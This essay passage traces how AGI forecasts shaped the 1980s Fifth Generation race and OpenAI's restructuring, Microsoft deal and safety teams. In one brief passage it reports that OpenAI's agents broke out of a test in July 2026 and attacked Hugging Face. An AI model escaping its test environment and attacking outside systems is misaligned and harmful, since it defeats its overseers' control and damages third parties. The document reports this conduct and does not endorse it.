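Feigenbaum also took his warning to Congress. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the main American government response, reports that he told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable. He recommended the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had funded his work for years, as one institution that could meet the challenge. Other computer scientists mocked him as an alarmist, but Congress listened. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to DARPA's director that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. As evidence of the threat in AI, he said, "Look what they have done to us in the automotive industry."

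### MCC and the change in antitrust law

American companies responded before the government did. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando, Florida. He was responding partly to Michael Dertouzos, head of MIT's computer science laboratory, who had been writing to company presidents about the Japanese plan. The meeting led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research company owned by competing firms. It opened in September 1983 with 19 members.

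Companies paid $150,000, and later $1 million, to join MCC, and then chose which research to fund. MCC worked on computer-aided design and manufacture, computer architecture, software and chip packaging. It held the resulting patents, and for three years each patent was open only to the companies that had funded the research behind it. By 1985 MCC's annual research budget was close to $70 million.

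MCC faced legal risks because cooperation between competitors can violate US antitrust law, and a company that loses an antitrust suit normally pays three times the damage it caused. IBM and AT&T both declined to join. One history of the field, which Roland and Shiman cite, attributes this to nervousness after their recent troubles with the Justice Department. In June 1983 a House committee held hearings on "Japanese Technological Advances and Possible United States Responses Using Research Joint Ventures". In 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which gave research consortia some protection from antitrust law and reduced their liability from triple damages to single damages.

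Japan clearly prompted this legislation, but much of the worry was about market share that American firms were already losing, and they had started cooperating to defend it. In 1979, two years before MITI's conference, the Pentagon began a joint programme with six large contractors to improve military chips. In 1982, forty firms set up a cooperative to fund semiconductor research at universities. The Fifth Generation plan extended the worry to AI.

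### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The US government's response began with Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and already wanted more money for research. He thought that thin funding in the 1970s had left university researchers with more good ideas than they could pursue. In autumn 1981, just as Japan unveiled its project, he suggested a large new programme to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper. Roland and Shiman consider the timing a coincidence. Cooper wanted to move research out of universities and into industry, and to help with President Reagan's expansion of the armed forces.

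Neither Cooper nor Kahn was especially afraid of ICOT. Cooper thought Japan mainly wanted computers to translate languages, and after visiting the country, both men concluded that it was far behind in AI and heading down the wrong path. But Cooper saw how useful the project could be in Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, and he claimed that he had gone to Japan to collect material for this argument. Cooper said this years afterwards and may have wanted to sound shrewd, but he is unlikely to have invented a story that reflects badly on him.

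This is an unusually clear case of justifying use, although some people inside the system believed the warning. Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, was seriously worried about the Japanese project, as was Dertouzos. Kahn was already citing Japan in his first proposal, in September 1982, to defend its cost of roughly $650 million to $730 million. He warned that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology, and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

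By the time DARPA published *Strategic Computing* in October 1983, the main argument had shifted to military need. The executive summary also remarks on economic strength but does not mention Japan. The plan describes an automatic aircraft-tracking radar that failed in a recent conflict when four enemy pilots approached as a group and then split up in different directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four, and engineers at home needed several days to correct the software. DARPA argued that future weapons would need computers that could adapt to such surprises.

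In both documents, Kahn mainly asked for more research on microelectronics, computer architecture and AI. The case for it rested largely on Japan in the 1982 proposal and on battlefield uses in the 1983 plan. Cooper had insisted on specific military applications because he thought Congress and the generals wouldn't pay for a broad "technology base". The plan therefore proposed a robotic vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and a battle-management system for the Navy.

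DARPA promised that the vehicle would cross 50 kilometres of country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, which it thought would take an expert system applying 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems applied only 50 to 100. Two members of a Pentagon advisory panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, doubted that AI was ready for such uses. Brooks thought the military should instead back powerful small computers, which commercial competition was already improving. Their objections appeared in December 1984, a year after Reagan had signed the funding into law.

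DARPA planned to spend $50 million in the first year, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third, with a total of about $600 million over five years. Battista had wanted more than $50 million for the first year. The forecast therefore helped bring about the programme by influencing the people who voted for it, even though the officials who asked for the money mostly didn't believe it. By 1993 DARPA had spent about $1 billion, more than twice what the Japanese project had cost.

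### Britain and the rest of Europe

Japan invited Britain to take part in the Fifth Generation project, and in October 1981 the Department of Industry sent academics, civil servants and business representatives to the conference to explore cooperation. Britain's largest computer company, ICL, was already negotiating with Fujitsu to ensure its survival, and those talks suggested that the Japanese would cooperate only in narrow areas. The government then set up the Alvey Programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990 and sponsored British research in information technology, including knowledge engineering, the building of expert systems. The civil servant Brian Oakley helped lead the programme. Japan's plan gave ministers an occasion to act, but Britain's computer industry would have been weak even if Japan had announced no plan.

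The European Community set up ESPRIT, its own information technology research programme. *Project START*, an article in a computing journal, lists ESPRIT, Alvey and MCC together as responses to the Japanese challenge. They did follow the Japanese project, but it is unclear how much of each programme Europeans would have wanted anyway. ICL, Bull of France and Siemens of Germany also opened a joint research centre in Munich. In 1985 Swedish companies and a university founded the Swedish Institute of Computer Science in reply to ICOT, one of the clearest cases of copying an institution from a feared rival.

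### What ICOT delivered

ICOT built five parallel machines, wrote an operating system and a programming language for them, and developed applications such as a program for legal reasoning. By 1992 its hardware had reached 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the target range MITI had set a decade earlier. One foreign reviewer, in the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, called this "a superb result, and an outstanding achievement". The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised ICOT for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for the large gains in speed from parallel processing.

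Hardly anybody wanted to buy ICOT's machines. Ordinary workstations and processors improved so quickly that they overtook its specialised hardware, and software that had once needed an expensive AI machine could run on a standard one. The languages also disappointed people. When several rules applied, ICOT's language made the computer commit to one and discard the alternatives. This made parallel work easier but gave up much of the benefit of logic programming, the ability to search through the alternatives for a proof. In June 1992 the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that critics who had once called the plan reckless now blamed it for missing its grand goals.

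Defenders of the Fifth Generation project reply that critics are judging it by the wrong goal. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the project was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive, and that its main purpose was basic research for the international community. Shapiro's 1983 account supports the claim about basic research but contradicts the claim that the project had no competitive aim. Dropping the commercial aim after it failed made the project look better than it was.

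The favourable reviews also came from people sympathetic to the project. The *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* explains that the organisers sought opinions from overseas scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project, and that the Japanese participants included MITI, the computer manufacturers and ICOT itself. Some reviews were still critical. *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* points out that most of the software ran only on ICOT's hardware, so researchers elsewhere could not use it or find its faults. MITI released the software later, when much of the chance for early feedback had gone.

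The best argument for the project is that it trained engineers, a benefit that didn't depend on whether anyone bought the machines. Every three years or so, ICOT sent them back to their companies with experience of basic research and contacts abroad. Nobody appears to have estimated the value of this training, and good engineers would have learned something elsewhere too.

### When expectations fell

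ICOT extended its ten-year main project by a year to finish and evaluate the work, ending it in March 1993. It then ran a two-year follow-on project to combine its technology with ordinary computers. In 1997 its successor, the Research Institute for Advanced Information Technology, was still publishing news of Fifth Generation technology, according to the institute's newsletter team (AITEC, 1997).

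The American programme changed its goal. By the late 1980s DARPA could see that the promised machine intelligence was not coming. It considered trying again, then moved towards high-performance computing for large numerical calculations. Roland and Shiman write that the strategy and even the tactics stayed the same. Funding continued under the old budget heading, and when government auditors noticed the switch in 1993, Congress didn't demand an explanation. This is consistent with the forecast having served mainly to justify the programme.

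DARPA also reorganised its computing offices three times. It opened a separate office for applications in November 1984. In June 1986 a single office replaced both that one and Kahn's former office, and in June 1991 two new offices replaced it. The difficulty of running so large a programme probably explains these changes better than events in Japan do.

The robotic vehicle never met the plan's goals, mainly because computer vision improved too slowly. Planning software did much better. One program for organising military transport was reportedly useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all the programme's spending on AI, though Roland and Shiman repeat this claim without figures. They conclude that DARPA failed to build the connected system it had promised, but probably spent the money at least as well as most government research programmes do. DARPA commissioned their study and then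 withdrew its support, so they had no obvious reason to flatter the agency, but they never gained full access to its records.

MCC spent about $300 million over its first eight years and long outlived the panic of 1983, though its membership turned over. The 1984 antitrust change reached more widely than any of the research programmes. By 1991 more than 173 consortia had registered under it, many of them with no connection to reasoning machines. The Swedish institute is still doing research under a slightly different name. A law that makes cooperation easier, or an institute with local sponsors, can survive after the original fear has gone because people find other uses for it.

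### How far this resembles a forecast of AGI

Some of what was forecast in the 1980s was close to AGI. Kahn's 1982 proposal ended with the separate abilities joined "into a single whole", which Roland and Shiman take to mean a thinking machine with human intelligence. DARPA's published plan promised computers with "human-like" abilities to plan and reason. Supporters also made the familiar political argument that a rival was about to take a decisive lead and the chance to respond would soon pass. Few of the people voting on the money could judge the technology for themselves.

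A country that loses industrial leadership can win it back or buy the leader's products. People who expect recursive self-improvement, however, fear that the runner-up in AGI may never catch up. If they are right, waiting could lead to far greater losses than American computer makers risked in 1983. The Americans were also reacting to a rival's forecast, which DARPA could investigate by sending people to Japan. When an AI company reorganises because of its own forecast, outsiders have a harder time checking that forecast.

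The Fifth Generation forecast redirected a great deal of money but was not self-fulfilling. Japan's rivals did little to cause this outcome, since ICOT lost mainly to cheap general-purpose computers that commercial competition would have improved anyway. ICOT reached its promised speed roughly on schedule, but the expected industrial leadership did not follow. A forecaster who predicts exactly when an AI system will pass a test can likewise be wrong about what happens next.

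## OpenAI's change from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, moved most of its staff into a capped-profit company in 2019, and turned that company into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Its leaders cited AGI at every step. Much of what they wrote to each other before the 2019 change is now public because Elon Musk later sued them.

### A charity to compete with Google

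In a May 2015 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that the technology should belong to the world through a nonprofit. When OpenAI (2015) announced the charity in December, it said that researchers without financial obligations could focus on benefiting humanity, and that the arrival of human-level AI was hard to predict. The founders were worried about a rival, but they justified the charity without predicting when AGI would arrive.

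Musk doubted the legal form even then, and told Altman in November that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. He also wanted to announce $1 billion in pledges, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. Musk eventually gave the charity under $45 million and other donors gave over $90 million, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

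### The 2017 forecast

On 12 July 2017, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, argued for far more money in an email that OpenAI (2024) released. He wrote that AI breakthroughs usually came from models that took seven to ten days to train, so faster hardware would allow bigger breakthroughs. He expected this hardware to become ten times faster every year for the next four to five years. In as little as four years, he thought, an overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, given the right algorithm, there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". Finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. On this schedule, AGI could arrive between 2023 and 2025, using less than $10 billion of hardware.

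His immediate request was much smaller. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run them for a year. A charity could afford that. OpenAI needed billions only if it expected to keep increasing its spending exponentially until it reached AGI.

The founders started discussing the legal form the next day. After a meeting with Musk, Greg Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit might no longer be right, and that Sutskever and Brockman himself agreed. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, calling it "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a plan for OpenAI to remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then become a for-profit company doing research and hardware, and eventually, at an unspecified date, become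 a government project. In August OpenAI's software beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called this "the triggering event".

The emails are good evidence of preparation, because Sutskever wrote down a forecast with dates and a cost, and within nine days the founders had a plan to change OpenAI's legal form. But OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was fighting Musk in court, and it wanted to show that Musk had supported a for-profit. Sutskever was also asking his main donor for money, which gave him a reason to sound confident. In the same email he predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, which was far too optimistic.

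### The fight over control

The founders agreed to form a company but disagreed about who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the chief executive role. On 15 September 2017 his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation to serve as the new company.

Five days later Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation, and why he cared so much about being chief executive. They also admitted that they had neglected the question of control because they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions.

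The forecast helped to stop the reorganisation as well as start it. Sutskever and Brockman had almost accepted a deal that would have given one founder 55% of the shares, which in an ordinary start-up would be a minor problem at most. They turned it down because they expected the company to build something that might make its owner a dictator.

Musk ended the talks. According to OpenAI, he had withheld funding during them, and the investor Reid Hoffman had covered salaries. The others said they would continue as a nonprofit. According to notes by Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, Brockman and Sutskever believed that a charity could raise hundreds of millions of dollars with a determined effort, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Both estimates were far below Sutskever's $10 billion.

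In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI "can really happen in the next ≤10 years". He said these people had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. In the same email he urged OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, doubted that OpenAI could compete with Google. He pointed out that Google's DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing power. He thought OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla, and warned that investors in an independent company might push its research in the wrong directions. Musk agreed and left the board in February.

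By March 2018 Altman was designing an investment for four or five large corporations, with returns capped at 50 times the money they put in. Zilis noted that the corporations seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons", so they may not have needed to believe in AGI. In December Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. OpenAI therefore still had ample cash when it announced its new company three months later, and was raising money for computers it expected to need in the future, as the forecast implied.

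### The Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and calls the timeline for reaching it uncertain. OpenAI was concerned that a race in the last stage before AGI might leave developers no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

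This promise depends on a forecast of a rival's success. If OpenAI's leaders put the rival's chance at 45%, they can carry on, but at 55% they should stop. Forecasters with the same evidence disagree by far more than that, so a leader who wanted to continue could honestly arrive at an estimate low enough to allow it. OpenAI named no outside judge and left the details to case-by-case agreements. It would also have to decide whether the rival shared its values.

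In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that played down AGI and left out the Charter's promise (Euronews, 2026). The Charter, including that promise, is still on OpenAI's website. Shortly before the new principles came out, Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology widely.

### Returns of up to 100 times

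In March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI said it had to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff in the coming years, and knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money and still put its mission first. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed documents accepting that OpenAI's Charter came before their returns.

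The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. TechCrunch noted that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect. Critics therefore feared that OpenAI would behave like any other start-up. OpenAI expected lower caps in later rounds. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, the company negotiated them with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits".

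OpenAI also gave a safety reason for the cap, explaining in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that unlimited returns for shareholders might give the company an incentive to take a catastrophic risk. The cap is fairly good evidence that the founders took AGI seriously, because it would matter mainly if the company became extremely valuable. It is weaker evidence about the investors, since those who thought AGI was nonsense would give up almost nothing by accepting a limit of 100 times their investment.

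### The AGI clause

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its pre-AGI technology. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would license some of its earlier technology to pay for building AGI. Forecasts of AGI therefore affected the value of Microsoft's rights, which were worth less if AGI was near.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* describes rules that would then have excluded the AGI system from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. This suggests that Microsoft would have kept its rights to older models. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes a harsher rule that would have ended the existing licences.

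A board could hardly apply the Charter's definition of AGI without arguing over which work counts as economically valuable. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as $100 billion in profits, the most that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to. This definition protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI, but it also meant that a very profitable chatbot might qualify while a brilliant but unprofitable scientific system might not.

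Under new terms with Microsoft that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that nobody had explained how the panel would work or what definition of AGI it would use. In April 2026, the companies removed most of the agreement's remaining ties to AGI in an amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced.

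| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI's nonprofit board | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | No decision needed for the terms below |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Excluded AGI | Until 2032, including models after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, with a cap on the total |

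A fixed end date would protect Microsoft from losing its licence early if OpenAI declared AGI. Suppose the licence is worth the same amount in each of the seven years from 2026 to 2032, and that at the end of each year there is a chance *q* that OpenAI declares AGI and the licence ends. Microsoft can expect 1 + (1 − *q*) + … + (1 − *q*)⁶ years of use, which is about six years if *q* is 5% and about four if *q* is 20%. Guaranteed rights until 2032 are therefore worth about one extra year to someone who doubts that AGI is close and about three to someone who expects it soon. Microsoft may have wanted these rights even if it didn't believe in AGI, because it feared that OpenAI would declare AGI to gain an advantage.

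In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. It may still apply to Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. In October 2025 the companies had agreed that those rights would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and Microsoft did not mention them in April.

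Competition explains the April amendment better than any new forecast of AGI. The amendment let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud company. Shortly before, Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). In the announcement, Microsoft praised the amendment's "greater predictability".

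### The plan to end nonprofit control

In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors used their power over the company to dismiss Altman. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, and did not give imminent AGI as the reason. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days with a mostly new board. The dispute showed that the nonprofit's control was much weaker in practice than on paper, because the directors could legally dismiss Altman but the company would be worth little if its researchers left.

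In September 2024 journalists reported that Altman planned to remove control from the nonprofit board and take billions of dollars in equity. The plan failed because charities in the United States answer to state attorneys general. OpenAI had incorporated its nonprofit in Delaware and had its headquarters in California, and officials in both states investigated. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later said that the regulators had influenced the plan mainly by asking that nonprofit governance continue and be sufficiently independent.

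OpenAI kept the other main part of the plan, abolishing the profit cap. It said the cap had made sense when it seemed that one AGI developer might dominate. It also said that public benefit corporations had become standard for companies such as Anthropic, which also has a trust that appoints directors. By this account, OpenAI changed its structure because it had more competitors, whether or not AGI was any closer.

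### The October 2025 recapitalisation

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new OpenAI Group PBC, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so. All shareholders now gain in proportion to their stakes when the company's value rises.

The charity gains from this exchange if the company's returns are modest and loses if they are very large. Suppose investors and employees had capped claims totaling $1 trillion, an invented figure, which the company paid first. The nonprofit would have received everything above $1 trillion under the old structure, and it gets 26% of all returns under the new one. The two amounts are equal when total returns are about $1.35 trillion. If returns are $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $260 billion instead of nothing. If they are $5 trillion,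 it gets $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion.

The charity therefore gave up the most in the scenario OpenAI expected in 2019, in which AGI would create "orders of magnitude more value" than the company owed its investors and staff. Someone who was sure of that forecast and cared only about the charity's money would probably have kept the cap. The argument for removing it is that investors would otherwise have put their money elsewhere, and the company might never have reached $5 trillion.

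OpenAI made this argument at a members' event that month. Kwon said AI needed far more computing power than the company had originally thought, and the new form would make it easier to raise the money (OpenAI, 2025). He also acknowledged that people might wonder why the change was needed, since OpenAI had been raising plenty of money under the old structure. His colleague Joshua Achiam said researchers constantly told him they needed more computing power, and he spoke of AGI "within a few years".

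The attorneys general did not block the deal. California's Rob Bonta told Fortune that his office had secured concessions to protect charitable assets and safety. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had criticised the restructuring, counted 20 concessions across the two states' agreements. The most important are:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
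- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce risks or halt a model's release.
- The committee's chair, and within a year at least one other nonprofit director, may not sit on the company's board.
- The company must publish the Charter and an annual report on its progress towards the mission.

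Outside pressure preserved the nonprofit's formal control and gave it specific powers over safety, but did not preserve the profit cap. With the nonprofit still in control, OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, which makes it hard to argue that the need for capital required an end to nonprofit control. Investors may have accepted that control because they expected it to affect them little, given that nearly the same people sit on the boards of the nonprofit and the company.

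### What the trial settled

Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity he had helped fund. He had given it $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had brought his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late. His claim that Microsoft had aided the breach then failed too, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory jury's finding, saying there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", DW reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

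OpenAI won Elon Musk's lawsuit because of a three-year deadline. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), so the verdict doesn't confirm OpenAI's account of why it changed. The correspondence is more useful because it shows that Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all favoured a for-profit in the summer of 2017, before they fell out over who would control it. Their ambitions explain why that deal collapsed and who ended up in charge, but the expected cost of AGI and the fear that Google would get there first better explain why they all wanted a company.

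The forecast explains much less about the 2025 restructuring. By then OpenAI already had a company that could take investment, and the main changes removed the cap on shareholders' returns and gave Microsoft rights that would continue after AGI was achieved. Investors want terms like these from any promising company. The forecast still mattered indirectly, because OpenAI would have needed much less money if it had not been trying to build AGI before its rivals.

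### The first year under the new structure

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain assessed how well OpenAI was keeping the 20 commitments. It rated five as compliant and presumed compliance on another eight, for which it had little public evidence. It rated three as potentially noncompliant, one as partly compliant and one as uncertain. It reached no verdict on two, the second nonprofit-only director and the first annual report, which OpenAI still had until late October to deliver.

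The best evidence that the new powers work came from the trial. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. Neither he nor OpenAI has publicly said which models were involved or what worried the committee.

The campaign was much more troubled by what happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The campaign could not find out what anyone had told the committee before the attack. It also found no sign that the nonprofit had any staff to help its part-time directors oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the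 nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety".

OpenAI's *Our structure* calls the company's structure the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Achiam said in October 2025 that critics doubted OpenAI's sincerity but "we are in fact totally sincere". After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. In August, the company slowed some of its training and promised new safeguards.

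The Foundation's spending is another sign of how seriously its leaders take their own timeline. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That was less than 1% of its assets, while a US private foundation normally has to pay out 5%. In August Altman predicted that by the end of the year OpenAI would have a system, at least internally, that he would call AGI. Not For Private Gain argued that a charity with so little time left should give money away much faster. However, most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, and Achiam hoped to use AGI to find cures for diseases. If that works, money spent after AGI arrives might achieve more than money spent before.

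## OpenAI's safety and research teams

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the announcement written by the team's two leaders, said that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". The leaders were Ilya Sutskever, whose 2017 email had forecast AGI as early as 2023, and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

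Sutskever and Leike did not say how likely superintelligence was to arrive early. They said they were very uncertain about the speed of progress, and chose to prepare for superintelligence rather than AGI because it was the harder problem. They also thought superintelligence might lead to human extinction, so even a small chance of an early arrival could justify one research team. The July 2027 deadline fits the forecast, since it left a couple of years before the decade ended.

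OpenAI trained its models partly by having people rate their answers and rewarding the models for highly rated ones. Sutskever and Leike expected this to fail once models did work that people could no longer judge. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it align more capable systems. The team would also use AI to help people evaluate other AI, search models automatically for problematic behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods caught them. Because the plan needed so much computing power, the 20% compute commitment was probably more important than the number of staff.

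### What Superalignment received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on six people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to 20%. It got far less in the company's quarterly budgets, and senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budgets. One of the six said that nobody had explained how to count the 20%, which was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year with most of the total in the fourth. OpenAI could have argued that most of the computing power was still to come, but it did not respond to Kahn.

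The team also lost its most powerful member, Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman came back. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over chips. Five of them thought the chip shortage got worse after that, while one said it had existed from the start.

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then told the remaining Superalignment staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team after ten months of a planned four years and moving them elsewhere in the company.

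OpenAI did not justify this by saying that superintelligence was further away. Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and emphasised testing models in development more than theories about future ones. According to Aaron Holmes of The Information, a technology news site, OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm rather than keep them separate. This is reasonable, because people who work beside a model's developers can notice problems earlier, but they also have to compete for chips with the projects they are supposed to check. Holmes thought critics had good reason to be sceptical, partly because the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power.

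The forecast helped OpenAI recruit. The 2023 announcement was also a job advertisement, urging machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch fields. OpenAI could recruit this way without providing the computing power it had pledged.

Many safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, including Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, who said he had gradually lost trust in the company's leaders. In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left.

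OpenAI later dissolved two more teams whose work was tied to AGI, called AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. Since September 2024, Mission Alignment had promoted the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams in early 2026 and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". He had left the company by August.

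### A research intern by September 2026

In October 2025, as it completed its change to a public benefit corporation, OpenAI set dates for building AI that does AI research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aimed for a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, Altman said in the same presentation that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure. The research dates gave investors a reason for this spending, as well as giving researchers a target.

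The 2028 goal closely resembles the plan for Superalignment. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher before mid-2027. Its later goal was to build an automated AI researcher less than a year after that, and it still argued that such a system could work on alignment. A safety team had led Superalignment, whereas the 2028 goal was for the whole research organisation.

In March 2026 Pachocki described the intern as a system that could take on tasks "that would take a person a few days", as quoted in Hvylya's *OpenAI sets September deadline for its first autonomous AI research intern*. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had met the goal, but by then it defined the intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These conditions make the goal easier to meet than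 if the system had to work alone.

OpenAI based its conclusion on its own measurements, published in *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though they also had more computing power.

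These figures are better evidence that OpenAI uses its agents heavily than that the agents match a competent intern. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 days as the amount of work OpenAI gives to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. Success rates had risen since January, but people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Naam's figures for ordinary work at the company suggest that its agents were reliable only on much shorter tasks. OpenAI did not give a threshold for meeting the goal.

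Some evidence suggests that the goals changed how OpenAI used its staff and chips. Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the company was refocusing its research on the goal, which it called its "North Star", and combining several lines of work to reach it. In the summer, the head of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, moved to studying the implications of recursive self-improvement. But OpenAI didn't publish the share of its computing power set aside for the project, as it had done for Superalignment, so outsiders can't calculate how much computing power the goal redirected. Researchers would also have used coding agents more even without a deadline, because the agents had become much better.

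### The reorganisations of 2026

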